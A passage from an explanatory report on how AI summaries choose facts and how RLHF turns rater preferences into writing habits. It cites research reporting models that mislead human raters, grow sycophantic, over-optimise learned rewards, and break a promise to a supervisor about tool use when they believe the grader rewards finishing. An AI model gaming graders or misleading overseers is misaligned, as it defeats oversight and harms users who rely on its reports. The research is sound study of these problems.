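Its successors were mostly designed to make the units clearer or the method cheaper. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes a 2019 version without weights, which would count the lorry and the alarm equally, and a later one in which software extracts the units. *QAPyramid* (2024) replaces loosely defined units with questions and answers, because researchers still disagreed about where one fact ends and the next begins. These changes make it easier to tell whether a fact is present, but not whether the reader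 needs it.

*The Sum of All Summaries* (Ai, Thronson and colleagues, 2026) scores each clause of a document from 0 to 5 by how many of five summaries draw on it. The researchers also asked language models to pick out the important clauses directly. Even with an example, GPT-5.6 Terra found only 45% of the clauses that at least one human summary had used, and Claude Sonnet 5 found 52%. When the models could see the summaries and only had to match clauses to them, they found 80% and 74%. Matching is easier, and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning to save money, but the gap is still a reason to be careful about treating a model's judgment of what matters as a measurement.

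### Finding what a summary leaves out

Omissions are hard for both raters and software to find because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to check. The paper proposes changing one fact in the source to a plausible alternative, then measuring how much this changes the probability that a language model assigns to the same summary. If the file were changed so that the alarm had sounded, Draft B would become much less probable but Draft A would hardly be affected, which suggests that Draft A omits the original fact.

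This resembles the rough test of relevance from the bridge example, which was to imagine that a fact were false. COVERAGE-TRACE tests whether the summary depends on the fact, whereas a fact is relevant only if the decision depends on it. The method could show that Draft A omits the alarm, but someone would first have to choose the alarm as a fact worth testing.

One measure from medicine comes closer to assessing relevance to a decision. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) describes software that lists the facts in a conversation between doctor and patient, finds those missing from the AI-written note and weights them by clinical importance. In one example, a patient's seemingly casual mention of going to Vermont to explore the mountains may be critical if the doctor suspects Lyme disease, which people catch from ticks.

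Standard measures wouldn't detect the loss of such a detail. In notes written by GPT-4, the number of omitted facts did not correlate with scores on ROUGE or on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words rather than their spelling.

### What models keep when space runs out

When nobody specifies who a summary is for, a model must choose facts by its own standard. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) infers that standard from what models leave out. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They reasoned that a model with less space should cut what it treats as least important, so anything still in the 10-word summary must rank highly.

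The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 sections on earlier research from papers about language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. To track what survived, the researchers followed four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote questions that summaries of each kind of document typically answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?"
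2. The researchers merged questions that asked for the same thing, which left between 10 and 21 for each kind of document.
3. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims.
4. A checking program counted how many of those claims each summary supported. If an answer had six claims and the summary supported three, the question scored 0.5.

The models ranked information in a fairly stable order. For clinical trials, even 10-word summaries tended to include the subject of the study and the condition treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. When a model summarised the same document five times, its choices of individual claims agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Models from the same company didn't consistently agree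 more with one another than with other companies' models.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.98 between repeated rankings of the questions by the same model. That figure is less impressive given that summaries made from randomly chosen text scored 0.92. Averaging over so many documents probably evens out most of the differences between runs.

Eighteen specialists, including three physicians for the clinical trials, rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5 so that the models could be compared with people. The models' behaviour had an average correlation of 0.24 with these ratings, against 0.22 for the randomly chosen text. The models did better on meetings, where most of those with published results scored above 0.5, against 0.16 for random text. On clinical trials they scored between 0.24 and 0.34, and random text scored 0.31.

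Specialists also disagreed with each other, which limits how closely a model could match them. The average correlation between two specialists was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for trials and only 0.16 for astrophysics. The summaries were also 200 words long, while the trial abstracts averaged only 290, so even text picked at random kept most of the content. But shorter summaries gave similar results for the trials, so the length limit doesn't explain why the models matched the physicians so poorly.

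Individual questions from the clinical trials show where the models and physicians differed. The table converts the models' behaviour to the physicians' scale of 1 to 5 and includes the ratings the models gave when the researchers asked them directly how important each question was.

| Question | Models' summaries | Models' direct rating | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
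| What significant statistical results are reported? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| How did the treated and control groups compare? | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| What implications or recommendations follow? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

All three physicians wanted the statistical results, but the models' summaries often dropped these and kept the implications, which one physician thought readers should work out for themselves. A doctor would need the results to judge the researchers' conclusion. Omitting them is more like choosing the national repair backlog over the gauge than like choosing a vivid anecdote.

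The researchers selected these examples, and the physicians rated the questions with no particular patient or prescription in mind. The direct ratings in the table are closer to the physicians' ratings than the summaries are. Across all the documents, GPT-4o's direct ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings and 0.50 with its own summaries. A model's direct ratings of importance are therefore an unreliable guide for developers to what its summaries will include.

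### Scoring a summary for one reader

The obvious fix is to tell the evaluator who the reader is. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a persona, which describes the reader's role, field, information needs and a question the reader has asked. The paper uses the persona in two new measures, both of which start by having a language model split the summary into single facts.

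Persona Precision is the share of a summary's facts that a model rates as relevant to the reader. For Persona Recall, the model lists what the reader would need from the source, then checks what share of the list the summary covers. Precision should fall when a summary contains padding, and recall should fall when it omits something the reader needs. ROUGE and the Pyramid method can't detect padding or omissions for a particular reader unless the reference summaries were written for that reader.

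The definition of relevance is still loose. Under the prompt for Persona Precision, a fact is relevant if it meets the reader's needs, helps answer the question or "relates to their domain of expertise". A lorry crashing through a parapet relates to a transport minister's domain, so Drafts A and B could both score 100%. They could also tie on Persona Recall. If the model lists the suspected crack, the bridge's accident record and the latest monitoring as what a transport minister needs to know about, each draft would cover two of the three.

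A role also stays the same from one decision to the next, so it can't show which facts the minister needs tonight. His question could show this if he thinks to mention the decision in it.

Cachola and colleagues tested their measures, along with many older ones, in two ways. They first altered summaries of scientific papers and checked whether each score changed as it should. For instance, adding sentences from unrelated papers should lower a score, and rewriting the summary at a different length with the same content should not change it. No measure passed every test it should have.

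The test with unrelated sentences is closest to the lorry story, and Persona Precision is meant to detect such material. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the average Persona Precision score didn't fall at any step as the researchers added up to five unrelated sentences. The single-word form of ROUGE fell at every step, because sentences from other papers share few words with the reference. But ROUGE gave lower scores to complete summaries than to partial ones, so it would be a poor replacement.

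The second test used real readers. Twenty volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, asked 140 questions from their own work. For each question, two models summarized the same ten research abstracts, once with the reader's description and once without. The volunteers then chose between two summaries 420 times, and the study's researchers checked which measures predicted those choices.

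None of the measures did as well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best reached 0.17. The two persona measures scored between −0.15 and −0.09, slightly worse than chance. The ordinary relevance scale did no better than chance, scoring 0.00 with one judge and −0.15 with the other.

Readers chose a summary written with a description of them over one written without it in 58.5% of 248 comparisons. When the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote both summaries, the estimate was about 65%, although the data are compatible with anything from 50% to 77%. Describing the reader seems to have helped the writing model more than it helped the judges.

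The failure may be partly due to the judges, which were fairly old and small open models, and a current one might do better. The summaries also drew on the same abstracts, so some pairs may have been too similar for any measure to tell apart. And the volunteers chose the summaries they preferred, but as with other ratings, those may not be the ones that would help them decide. A measure could fail to predict these choices and still identify useful facts, but nobody has shown that these measures do.

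Cachola and colleagues attribute the problem to their measures, which treat every need as equally important and ignore what the reader already knows. Both faults matter in the bridge example. A score that gave the gauge result a weight of 5.3 and the accident record a weight of 0 would distinguish the drafts, but calculating those weights requires knowing the options and the costs, which no description of the reader's job contains.

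### Is a model's own sense of importance a safe default?

The models in the salience study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones choose more like people. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used 120 web pages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes on Glasp, the researchers' company's platform. They asked models to rank every sentence by importance and kept the top fifth. GPT-5.4's top fifth included 38% of the sentences that many readers had highlighted, but only 20% of the sentences, matched for length and position on the page, that fewer or no readers had highlighted. A single human reader predicted the other readers' highlights about as well as GPT-5.4 did.

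This seems to conflict with the salience study's weak correlations, a conflict the researchers don't resolve. One possible explanation is that matching a typical reader isn't very hard. A second paper by Nakayashiki and Watanabe, *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), measured how much readers agree among themselves. On a typical page of 70 sentences, two readers who each marked 14 had about four in common. Sentence position and length alone would produce nearly that much overlap.

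People also highlight what they want to keep, which may not be what they need. In the seductive-details experiment, the adults who read about insects listed some of the irrelevant material as important, and they might well have highlighted it. A model that matched such readers perfectly would include that material in its summaries.

The second paper gives more reason to worry about having one model check another's work. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, shared about nine of their 14 sentences, more than twice as many as two readers did. The comparison favours the models, because it used each model's top choices but a random selection from each reader's marks. Treating both the same way halved the gap. If one model leaves the alarm out of a briefing because it seems minor, a second model may well fail to flag the omission when asked whether anything important is missing.

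Models change their choices when the stated goal changes. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of its usual agreement with itself when the request was reworded but its purpose stayed the same, and only 39% when it was asked to predict what a reader would highlight instead of ranking sentences by importance. Part of that drop may be due to poorer selection, since the new choices matched real readers slightly less well. But the drop also suggests that what a model treats as important depends partly on the request, which a user can change.

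A current model's choices are a reasonable default for someone who wants the gist of an article, about as good as another reader's, but they aren't a safe default for a briefing. None of these studies tested whether a model given a file kept the fact a decision depended on, so the size of the risk is unknown. A more capable model should pose less risk when the file makes the decision clear, since it can work out what a minister would want from a paper headed "Options for closing the bridge tonight". It wouldn't have that clue in an engineering file that doesn't mention the decision.

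## How does training turn a rater's preference into a writing habit?

What a model keeps in a summary depends on how developers tuned it, as well as on what the user asks for. Tuning favours whichever drafts score higher, so a mild preference among raters can become close to a rule. If raters slightly preferred the lorry story, the model could use it in nearly every briefing, rather than in the slightly more than half that would result from simply copying their choices. The evidence comes from ratings and from the behaviour of models that summarised web posts, answered questions or wrote code. No known study has traced the process in briefings.

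### From 60% of choices to 94% of drafts

Suppose raters compare pairs of bridge briefings that differ only in whether they include the lorry driver's escape, and they pick the version with the escape 60% of the time. To fit those choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model must score that version higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41.

Before tuning, the writing model includes the story in 20% of its drafts. Developers want it to earn higher rewards without drifting too far from its original writing, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike the drafts that raters saw. They therefore subtract a penalty from each draft's reward:

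Adjusted reward = reward − β × ln(new probability of the draft/old probability of the draft)

The number β (beta) is the price of drifting. A high β keeps the model close to its starting habits, and a low β lets it pursue rewards. Ideal tuning stops when every draft has the same adjusted reward, because until then the model can gain by writing the better-scoring drafts more often. Setting the adjusted rewards equal gives:

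New probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". At the start, the odds of a vivid draft are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β = 1, tuning multiplies these odds by exp(0.41), or about 1.5, which raises the share of vivid drafts from 20% to 27%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, a total factor of about 60.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Vivid drafts after tuning |
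|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.35 | 3.2 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.9% |

The 60% and the 20% are illustrative, and real tuning only approximates the formula, but the low values of β are realistic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) put rewards on the same scale and used values from 0.05 to 0.35, with 0.05 for the final models. With β that low, the penalty hardly restrains a single habit. Drift is usually measured by averaging the logarithm in the penalty over the new model's drafts. By that measure, going from the story in 20% of drafts to the story in every draft is a drift of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6, whereas the paper's final models drifted by 14 and 18.

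Gentle tuning can produce the same result over several rounds. Suppose a developer tunes with β = 1, collects new ratings and repeats the process from the new model. If raters still choose the vivid version 60% of the time, more than half the drafts include the story after four rounds, and 94% do after ten. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a real case involving length, where long answers that win one round make the next round's answers longer. In the comparisons its method generated automatically, the winning answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing one, until a length penalty removed the difference.

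*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that a shift in judgment shared by many raters passes into the reward model and then into the writing model, while independent errors shrink as developers combine more choices. One rater's love of accident stories and another's hatred of them cancel out, but if gauges bore nearly everyone, collecting more ratings only measures that boredom more precisely. The paper adds that nobody has measured how large the effect is in real systems.

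### When people stopped liking the summaries

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). People preferred the summaries of a model trained on raters' choices over human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

The researchers then varied how hard they tuned the writing model against an earlier version of the reward model. Light tuning produced summaries that people liked more. With harder tuning, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they preferred the summaries with lower rewards. This is over-optimisation of a learned reward, in which the writing model learns to produce drafts that the reward model scores too highly.

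Samples from a model that had drifted by 250 read like parodies of a desperate post. One person had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. The model's summary said he "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, and another summary said the same of a landlord with a broken fridge to repair. Several summaries end in "pls halp". The summaries still give the rough gist of each post, but the model wrote almost all of them in the same overwrought style.

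This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that training produces a dramatic style, but the raters didn't like these summaries, so developers could discover the fault by asking them again. In the 60% example, the reward model matches the raters' preferences, and a second round of ratings would confirm that they like the lorry story. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends combining several reward models, and notes that larger reward models and more data also help. These remedies bring the reward closer to what raters want, which doesn't help a minister if the raters want the lorry story.

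### Growth in length and confidence

Writing longer answers is the best-documented habit that models learn from this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Singhal, Xu and Goyal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found in three settings that rewards rose mainly because answers got longer. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from the full training. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same habit, including in summaries, with a method that uses no separate reward model and tunes the writing model directly on raters' choices.

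Some of the extra length is worth having. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tried to separate the effect of useful detail from that of length alone in three models tuned directly on preferences. Tuning raised their win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points on a standard test, and by 3.2 to 7.0 points on a version that matched the lengths of the answers. Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain remained, much more than Singhal and colleagues' result would suggest. The models and tests differed, so both results may be right. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries also grew longer, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length.

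Confident wording also seems to become more common, and the reward model may exaggerate the raters' preference for it before tuning begins. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found hedging expressions in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, a small difference. But the reward model it tested gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. These measurements aren't strictly comparable, because one counts expressions and the other scores statements. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) likewise found that every reward model it tested favoured answers that stated high confidence.

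Hosking and colleagues, whose raters missed most of the errors in authoritative texts, also compared the models that wrote those texts. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others. The researchers call this finding preliminary because they had no untuned versions of the same models for comparison.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured approval and correctness in question answering and programming. Training made people approve of more answers without necessarily making the answers more correct. People also accepted wrong answers more often, which is evidence about their judgement as well as their ratings. Training with a more accurate reward improved correctness and made the model mislead people far less often, so the problem was what the original reward measured.

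### Habits that nobody rewarded

Training may lead a model to use more anecdotes even if raters don't like them. If the better-written drafts contain more anecdotes, raters who care only about clear prose will choose more drafts with anecdotes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that a trait's average level rises whenever training makes the outputs that have it more likely, whatever the reason. Their equation is the one biologists use for traits under natural selection.

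In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for answering correctly. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were correct, training three copies of the model at each level, and then gave every copy wrong suggestions. When the training suggestions had been right half the time, one of the three copies followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 75% and at 90%, two of the three did. Copies trained with mostly wrong suggestions ignored the wrong suggestions. The model could learn the arithmetic, since it reached 99% accuracy when trained without suggestions.

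A briefing model could similarly learn to open with an incident because incidents accompanied good drafts in training, and keep doing so even when the incident is irrelevant to the decision. Copies with identical settings also split, so one training run that doesn't produce the habit is weak evidence that the next one won't. But the rewards here came from an automatic check of the answers, not a person's rating.

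### Writing for the grader

A model may also work out what its grader wants and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. When graders and users want the same thing, a model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to serve its users, so the researchers made the two preferences conflict. They retrained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as memos and articles, claiming that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted the opposite. They retrained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then compared the two copies' behaviour to see whose wishes the model followed.

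In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then got a coding task that required the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Later versions also followed the grader's preference more on trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks, averaged over 14 coding tests. The model's choices changed comparatively little over the training run when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, so it had become more responsive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

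Similarly, a model writing briefings might include the lorry story when it expects a rater to read them and write differently for a minister. Tests by the same raters wouldn't reveal the difference. The late version broke its promise at close to its usual rate when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, but the rate dropped to 9% when it believed that honesty scored well. More hopefully, then, a model this responsive might write more relevant briefings if it believed that its grader rewarded relevance.

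Both ideas are speculation. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the grader in their documents was software that scores code. They didn't test vividness, summaries or human raters.

### When the effect stays small

The same process can remove the lorry story if drafts without it score higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this with sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on questions where agreement scored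 higher, and less where correction did.

Training can therefore serve the minister if raters value relevance enough. Suppose they prefer a draft with the story to one without it 60% of the time, and a draft with the gauge result to one without it 70% of the time. If each draft has room for only one of the two, the gauge result earns a higher reward by 0.85 − 0.41, or 0.44. Starting from 20% of drafts with the story and 80% with the gauge result, tuning with β = 1 cuts the story's share to 14%, and β = 0.1 cuts it to 0.3%. If there is room for both, the story displaces nothing, and the model learns to include it as well. A tight length limit thus protects the minister, but only when raters see the value of what the story would displace.

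Training can make a habit more common even when raters score it lower on average. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of change as tuning gets stronger. Suppose nine in ten accident stories are clumsy and score 0.5 below a plain draft, while one in ten is gripping and scores 1 above it. The average story then scores below the plain draft, and with light tuning (β = 1) the share of drafts with a story falls from 20% to 17%. With stronger tuning (β = 0.1) it rises above 99%, and nearly all of the stories are gripping ones. A developer who checked only the lightly tuned model would conclude that training was making the stories less common.

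The result also depends on how often the starting model includes the story, because tuning can only multiply that rate. If one draft in 10,000 included it, a 60% preference with β = 0.1 would raise the share to about 0.6%.

Tuning also doesn't directly favour vividness if the reward model can't detect it, but that is a poor safeguard. Even in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model could tell a correct summary from one that swapped people's roles about 97% of the time. A reward model too crude to detect a lorry hanging over a river would probably also fail to detect the importance of a silent alarm, and it might still reward the length or fluency that came with the story.

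Developers could instead subtract a penalty for the unwanted trait, as both Soubki and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues propose. In the 60% example, subtracting 0.41 from the reward of every draft with the story would keep its share at 20%. But a penalty on all vivid writing would also lower the reward for the opening about the engineer watching the gauge all night, which is vivid and relevant.

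## Does telling raters what the decision is change what they reward?

A penalty on vivid writing can't distinguish the lorry driver's escape from the engineer who watched the gauge all night, because they differ in their relevance to the decision. Raters usually don't know what the decision is. Developers could tell them with a decision statement, a short note that names the decision, the options, the deadline and what would change the choice. No known study has tried this with AI-written briefings. The nearest experiments gave raters and reward models other kinds of context, and measured ratings rather than what readers understood or decided.

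### A decision statement for the bridge

The minister's office might write:

- Decision: whether to close the old road bridge tonight.
- Options: close it to all traffic, or leave it open until engineers can inspect the girder.
- Deadline: 10 p.m.
- What would change the choice: evidence that the chance of a crack in the main girder is well above or below 5%.

In the bridge example, the two options are equally good at 5%. An official without such figures could write "evidence that the girder is sounder than we feared".

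The two 16-word drafts that ROUGE compared both say that engineers suspect a crack. Draft A adds the lorry accident and Draft B adds the silent alarm. Without the statement of the decision, a careful rater could still prefer Draft A. With it, the rater can check whether each added sentence gives information about the girder. Only the one about the alarm does, so the rater should prefer Draft B. If the decision were whether to pay for a stronger parapet, the same rater should pick Draft A. The statement therefore doesn't build in a preference for dull writing, as a penalty would.

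Stating the decision can change which draft gets the higher reward even if some raters ignore the statement. Suppose raters without the statement pick Draft A 70% of the time, which gives it a reward 0.85 higher than Draft B's, while raters who use the statement pick Draft B 95% of the time. If half the raters use it, Draft B wins 62.5% of the comparisons and its reward is 0.51 higher. Draft B gets the higher reward once more than about 31% of raters use the statement, and training then amplifies the preference for Draft B. These percentages are invented, and the real ones would depend on how carefully raters read.

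The statement could also help raters notice omissions, because a rater who has read the fourth line would expect the briefing to mention the state of the girder. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that people who test AI systems give their readers a similar note, explaining which decisions the results will inform and which results would lead to specific actions, such as not releasing a system.

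### What happened when raters had context

The right answer to a question often depends on something the person asking hasn't mentioned. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants may suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure.

The researchers began with 3,580 questions from five collections used to test chatbots. Three language models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. The models generated up to ten follow-up questions for each, with possible answers. For someone who wanted a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, the follow-ups covered the budget, the activities and who else was going. GPT-4o then selected one answer to each follow-up, and together the answers in effect described a made-up user. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the follow-up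 questions important.

Raters then compared answers from three pairs of now-outdated models in three settings: neither the rater nor the model writing the answers had the context, only the rater had it, or both did. Three people judged each of 100 examples for every pair and setting, for a total of 2,700 ratings. They were paid for about seven minutes per example, roughly five times as long as Hosking and colleagues' raters typically spent.

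Context made raters agree more often. People's judgements matched the majority about 3 to 5 percentage points more often when only the rater had the context, and 3 to 9 points more often when the model had it too. Only the largest of these six increases was statistically significant. Among automated judges, agreement rose by about 3 to 11 points, and all six increases were significant.

Raters still didn't agree much. Three raters choosing at random between the first answer, the second and a tie would score 63% on this measure, or more if they rarely chose ties. The real raters scored 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that raters made better choices, since they could all be following the same bad cue.

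The context also changed some of the winners. The table shows how often each model won in one of the three pairs. Ties make up the rest.

| Who had the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini 1.5 Flash | Judges: GPT-4o | Judges: Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Rater only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Rater and model | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

The middle row is the fairest test of whether context changes what raters reward, because only the raters had it; the models wrote without it, as in the first row. Automated judges reversed their preference in all three pairs, including from Gemini to GPT-4o. People kept the same preference in all three pairs, and reversed it in two only when the models had written new answers using the context. For people, most of the change in rankings may therefore have come from giving the context to the models rather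 than to the raters. But each human figure is based on fewer than 100 usable verdicts, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect on raters.

When raters had context, the share of their explanations that relied on surface features such as style, tone or length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. This finding is the closest to the lorry story because it suggests that people give less weight to general appeal when they know what the answer is for.

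Part of the effect may come from how the researchers presented the context. Human raters who saw the context checked each answer against every requirement in a list before giving an overall verdict. The automated judges were told to check each requirement, choose the answer that met more of them and mention this in their explanation. Raters without context did none of this. A checklist could make anyone more consistent and less interested in style, even if its requirements had little to do with the user. And when GPT-4o sorted the explanations, it counted "context adherence" as a reason about content, so raters automatically seemed less superficial if they mentioned the list they had just filled in. A group that read the context without the checklist would have helped to separate the effect of the context from that of the checklist.

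The experiment didn't involve briefings, decisions or vivid details, and some of the follow-up questions were about the length, format or tone the user wanted, which are themselves surface features. The experiment reasonably supports the idea that context changes ratings, but it can't show that raters given a decision statement would prefer the gauge result to the lorry story.

### Can a reward model use the statement?

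The reward model also needs the statement of the decision as input. If it gets only the drafts, it will learn a compromise between the choices that raters made for different decisions.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate two ways in which a reward model can go wrong. It can misjudge the drafts even when it knows the context, or it can guess the wrong context. Here the context is the decision, and the "gap" is how much better Draft B is than Draft A:

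Error in the gap ≤ (error when the model knows the real decision) + (difference between its gap for the real decision and its gap for the guessed one)

Suppose the true gap is 3. A reward model told that the decision is about tonight's closure would put it at 2.5. Without that statement, the model scores the drafts as if the minister were choosing a parapet and puts the gap at −1. Of this error of 4, 0.5 comes from misjudging the drafts and 3.5 from assuming the wrong decision, and the statement removes only the 3.5.

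Pitis and colleagues tested whether models use context by building pairs of answers in which the better one depended entirely on the context. One request was for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay with nutritional facts was better for a student in a nutrition class, and one on the restaurant trade for a student in a business competition. A model that ignored the context could do no better than chance.

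Without context, every model scored about 50%. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, scored 90% when given a criterion, a sentence saying which features mattered, but only 75% when given a scenario, which described the person's situation and left the model to work out what mattered. If this pattern holds for briefings, the last line of the decision statement is the most useful, because "evidence about a crack in the main girder" is much closer to a criterion than "The minister must decide tonight about the bridge", which is a scenario.

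Training helped a great deal. A small reward model trained partly on these pairs scored 98% with criteria and 96% with scenarios. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the pairs so that the right choice was clear, so real briefings would probably be harder to judge.

Even blunt instructions had little effect on some models. In another test, the added context was that the user wanted bad examples, so poor answers should have received higher ratings. A model following this instruction should have disagreed with people's original choices most of the time. One popular reward model still agreed with them 72% of the time, compared with 77% without the added context. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 39%, so it followed the instruction better, but still far from perfectly. Developers shouldn't assume that a reward model uses a decision statement just because it is in the input. They could check by replacing tonight's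 closure with the parapet decision and seeing whether the preferred draft changes.

Evidence is mixed on whether automated judges can score a text against a reader's goals. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) scored meeting summaries on seven qualities, including relevance and how well they served the reader's overall goals. Its automated scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 on average. But Cachola and colleagues found that their judges did no better than chance at predicting which summaries real readers preferred. Scoring one quality at a time may be easier than predicting a preference, and neither study was about decisions.

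### Naming the decision or describing the reader

An office that finds decision statements awkward might give raters a profile of the minister instead. A profile would be easier to reuse, but the evidence favours a short note about the decision.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six reward models and automated judges on invented users with known values and style preferences. Given only the facts about the user that were relevant to a choice, the best models picked the right answer more than 99% of the time. Given the full profile, which had about 200 statements of the user's values, they scored 75% at most. The researchers had kept only examples that GPT-4.1 got right with the relevant facts alone, which makes the 99% less impressive. The drop still suggests that irrelevant context can distract a judge.

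When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by about 33 points on average. A judge given the minister's profile might similarly give more weight to his liking for lively openings than to his interest in keeping bridges safe. *PairPref* (2026) tests AI assistants for this kind of mistake. It keeps a user's preference and request the same but changes the situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other.

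Profiles can also make models too agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people and tested five models on giving personal advice. Adding a summary of what a chatbot would remember about the user increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

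*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, suggests that the problem persists. It counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points, while long analytical text unrelated to the user lowered it slightly. A decision statement resembles the analytical text more than the profile, provided it leaves out the minister's opinions. But both studies tested models that were writing answers, so they are only indirect evidence about raters and judges.

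### When nobody will name the decision

Ministers often don't know what they will have to decide, or don't want anyone else to know. A president considering a military strike won't explain it to raters paid by the hour. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem for decades, even though their staff are cleared to keep secrets. Kerbel and Olcott, in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, a 2010 article in the CIA's journal, quote a 1971 review that blamed a glut of reporting partly on the reader, who "frequently fails to specify his product needs".

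However, raters don't need the real decision if the aim is to train models to choose facts that fit any decision statement they receive. Developers could reward this using invented decisions, or old ones that are no longer secret. Officials could then supply the secret statement when they ask for a draft. For old decisions, somebody would have to write the statement from what the minister knew at the time, since knowing the outcome makes some facts look more important than they were.

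A reader who doesn't know what he needs may be able to work it out in conversation. Kerbel and Olcott recommend something like the "reference interview", in which librarians ask questions to find out what a visitor is really looking for. A private secretary could do this in five minutes, and an AI system could ask the minister which options are still open before it writes anything.

Inferring the need from past behaviour is less promising. Pitis and colleagues had a model write user profiles from earlier choices, then tested how well their reward model predicted new ones. Its accuracy was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile based on two choices, 76% with one based on 32, and 80% with the true profile. But past choices may reveal tastes instead of needs. A system that learned from George W. Bush's requests would have included the raw list of threats that his chief of staff thought he shouldn't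 be reading.

Reward models may also make poor use of the choices themselves. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often a model's prediction changed when a user's recorded preferences were reversed. A very small model's predictions changed about 7% of the time on one dataset and 21% on another, and telling the model to pay attention to the preferences did not reliably help.

### One briefing for several decisions

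The same briefing on the bridge might go to a minister deciding on the closure and a council deciding on the parapet. A statement that names only one of these decisions would serve the other reader badly, as the 45-minute claim, written for military planners, served MPs badly.

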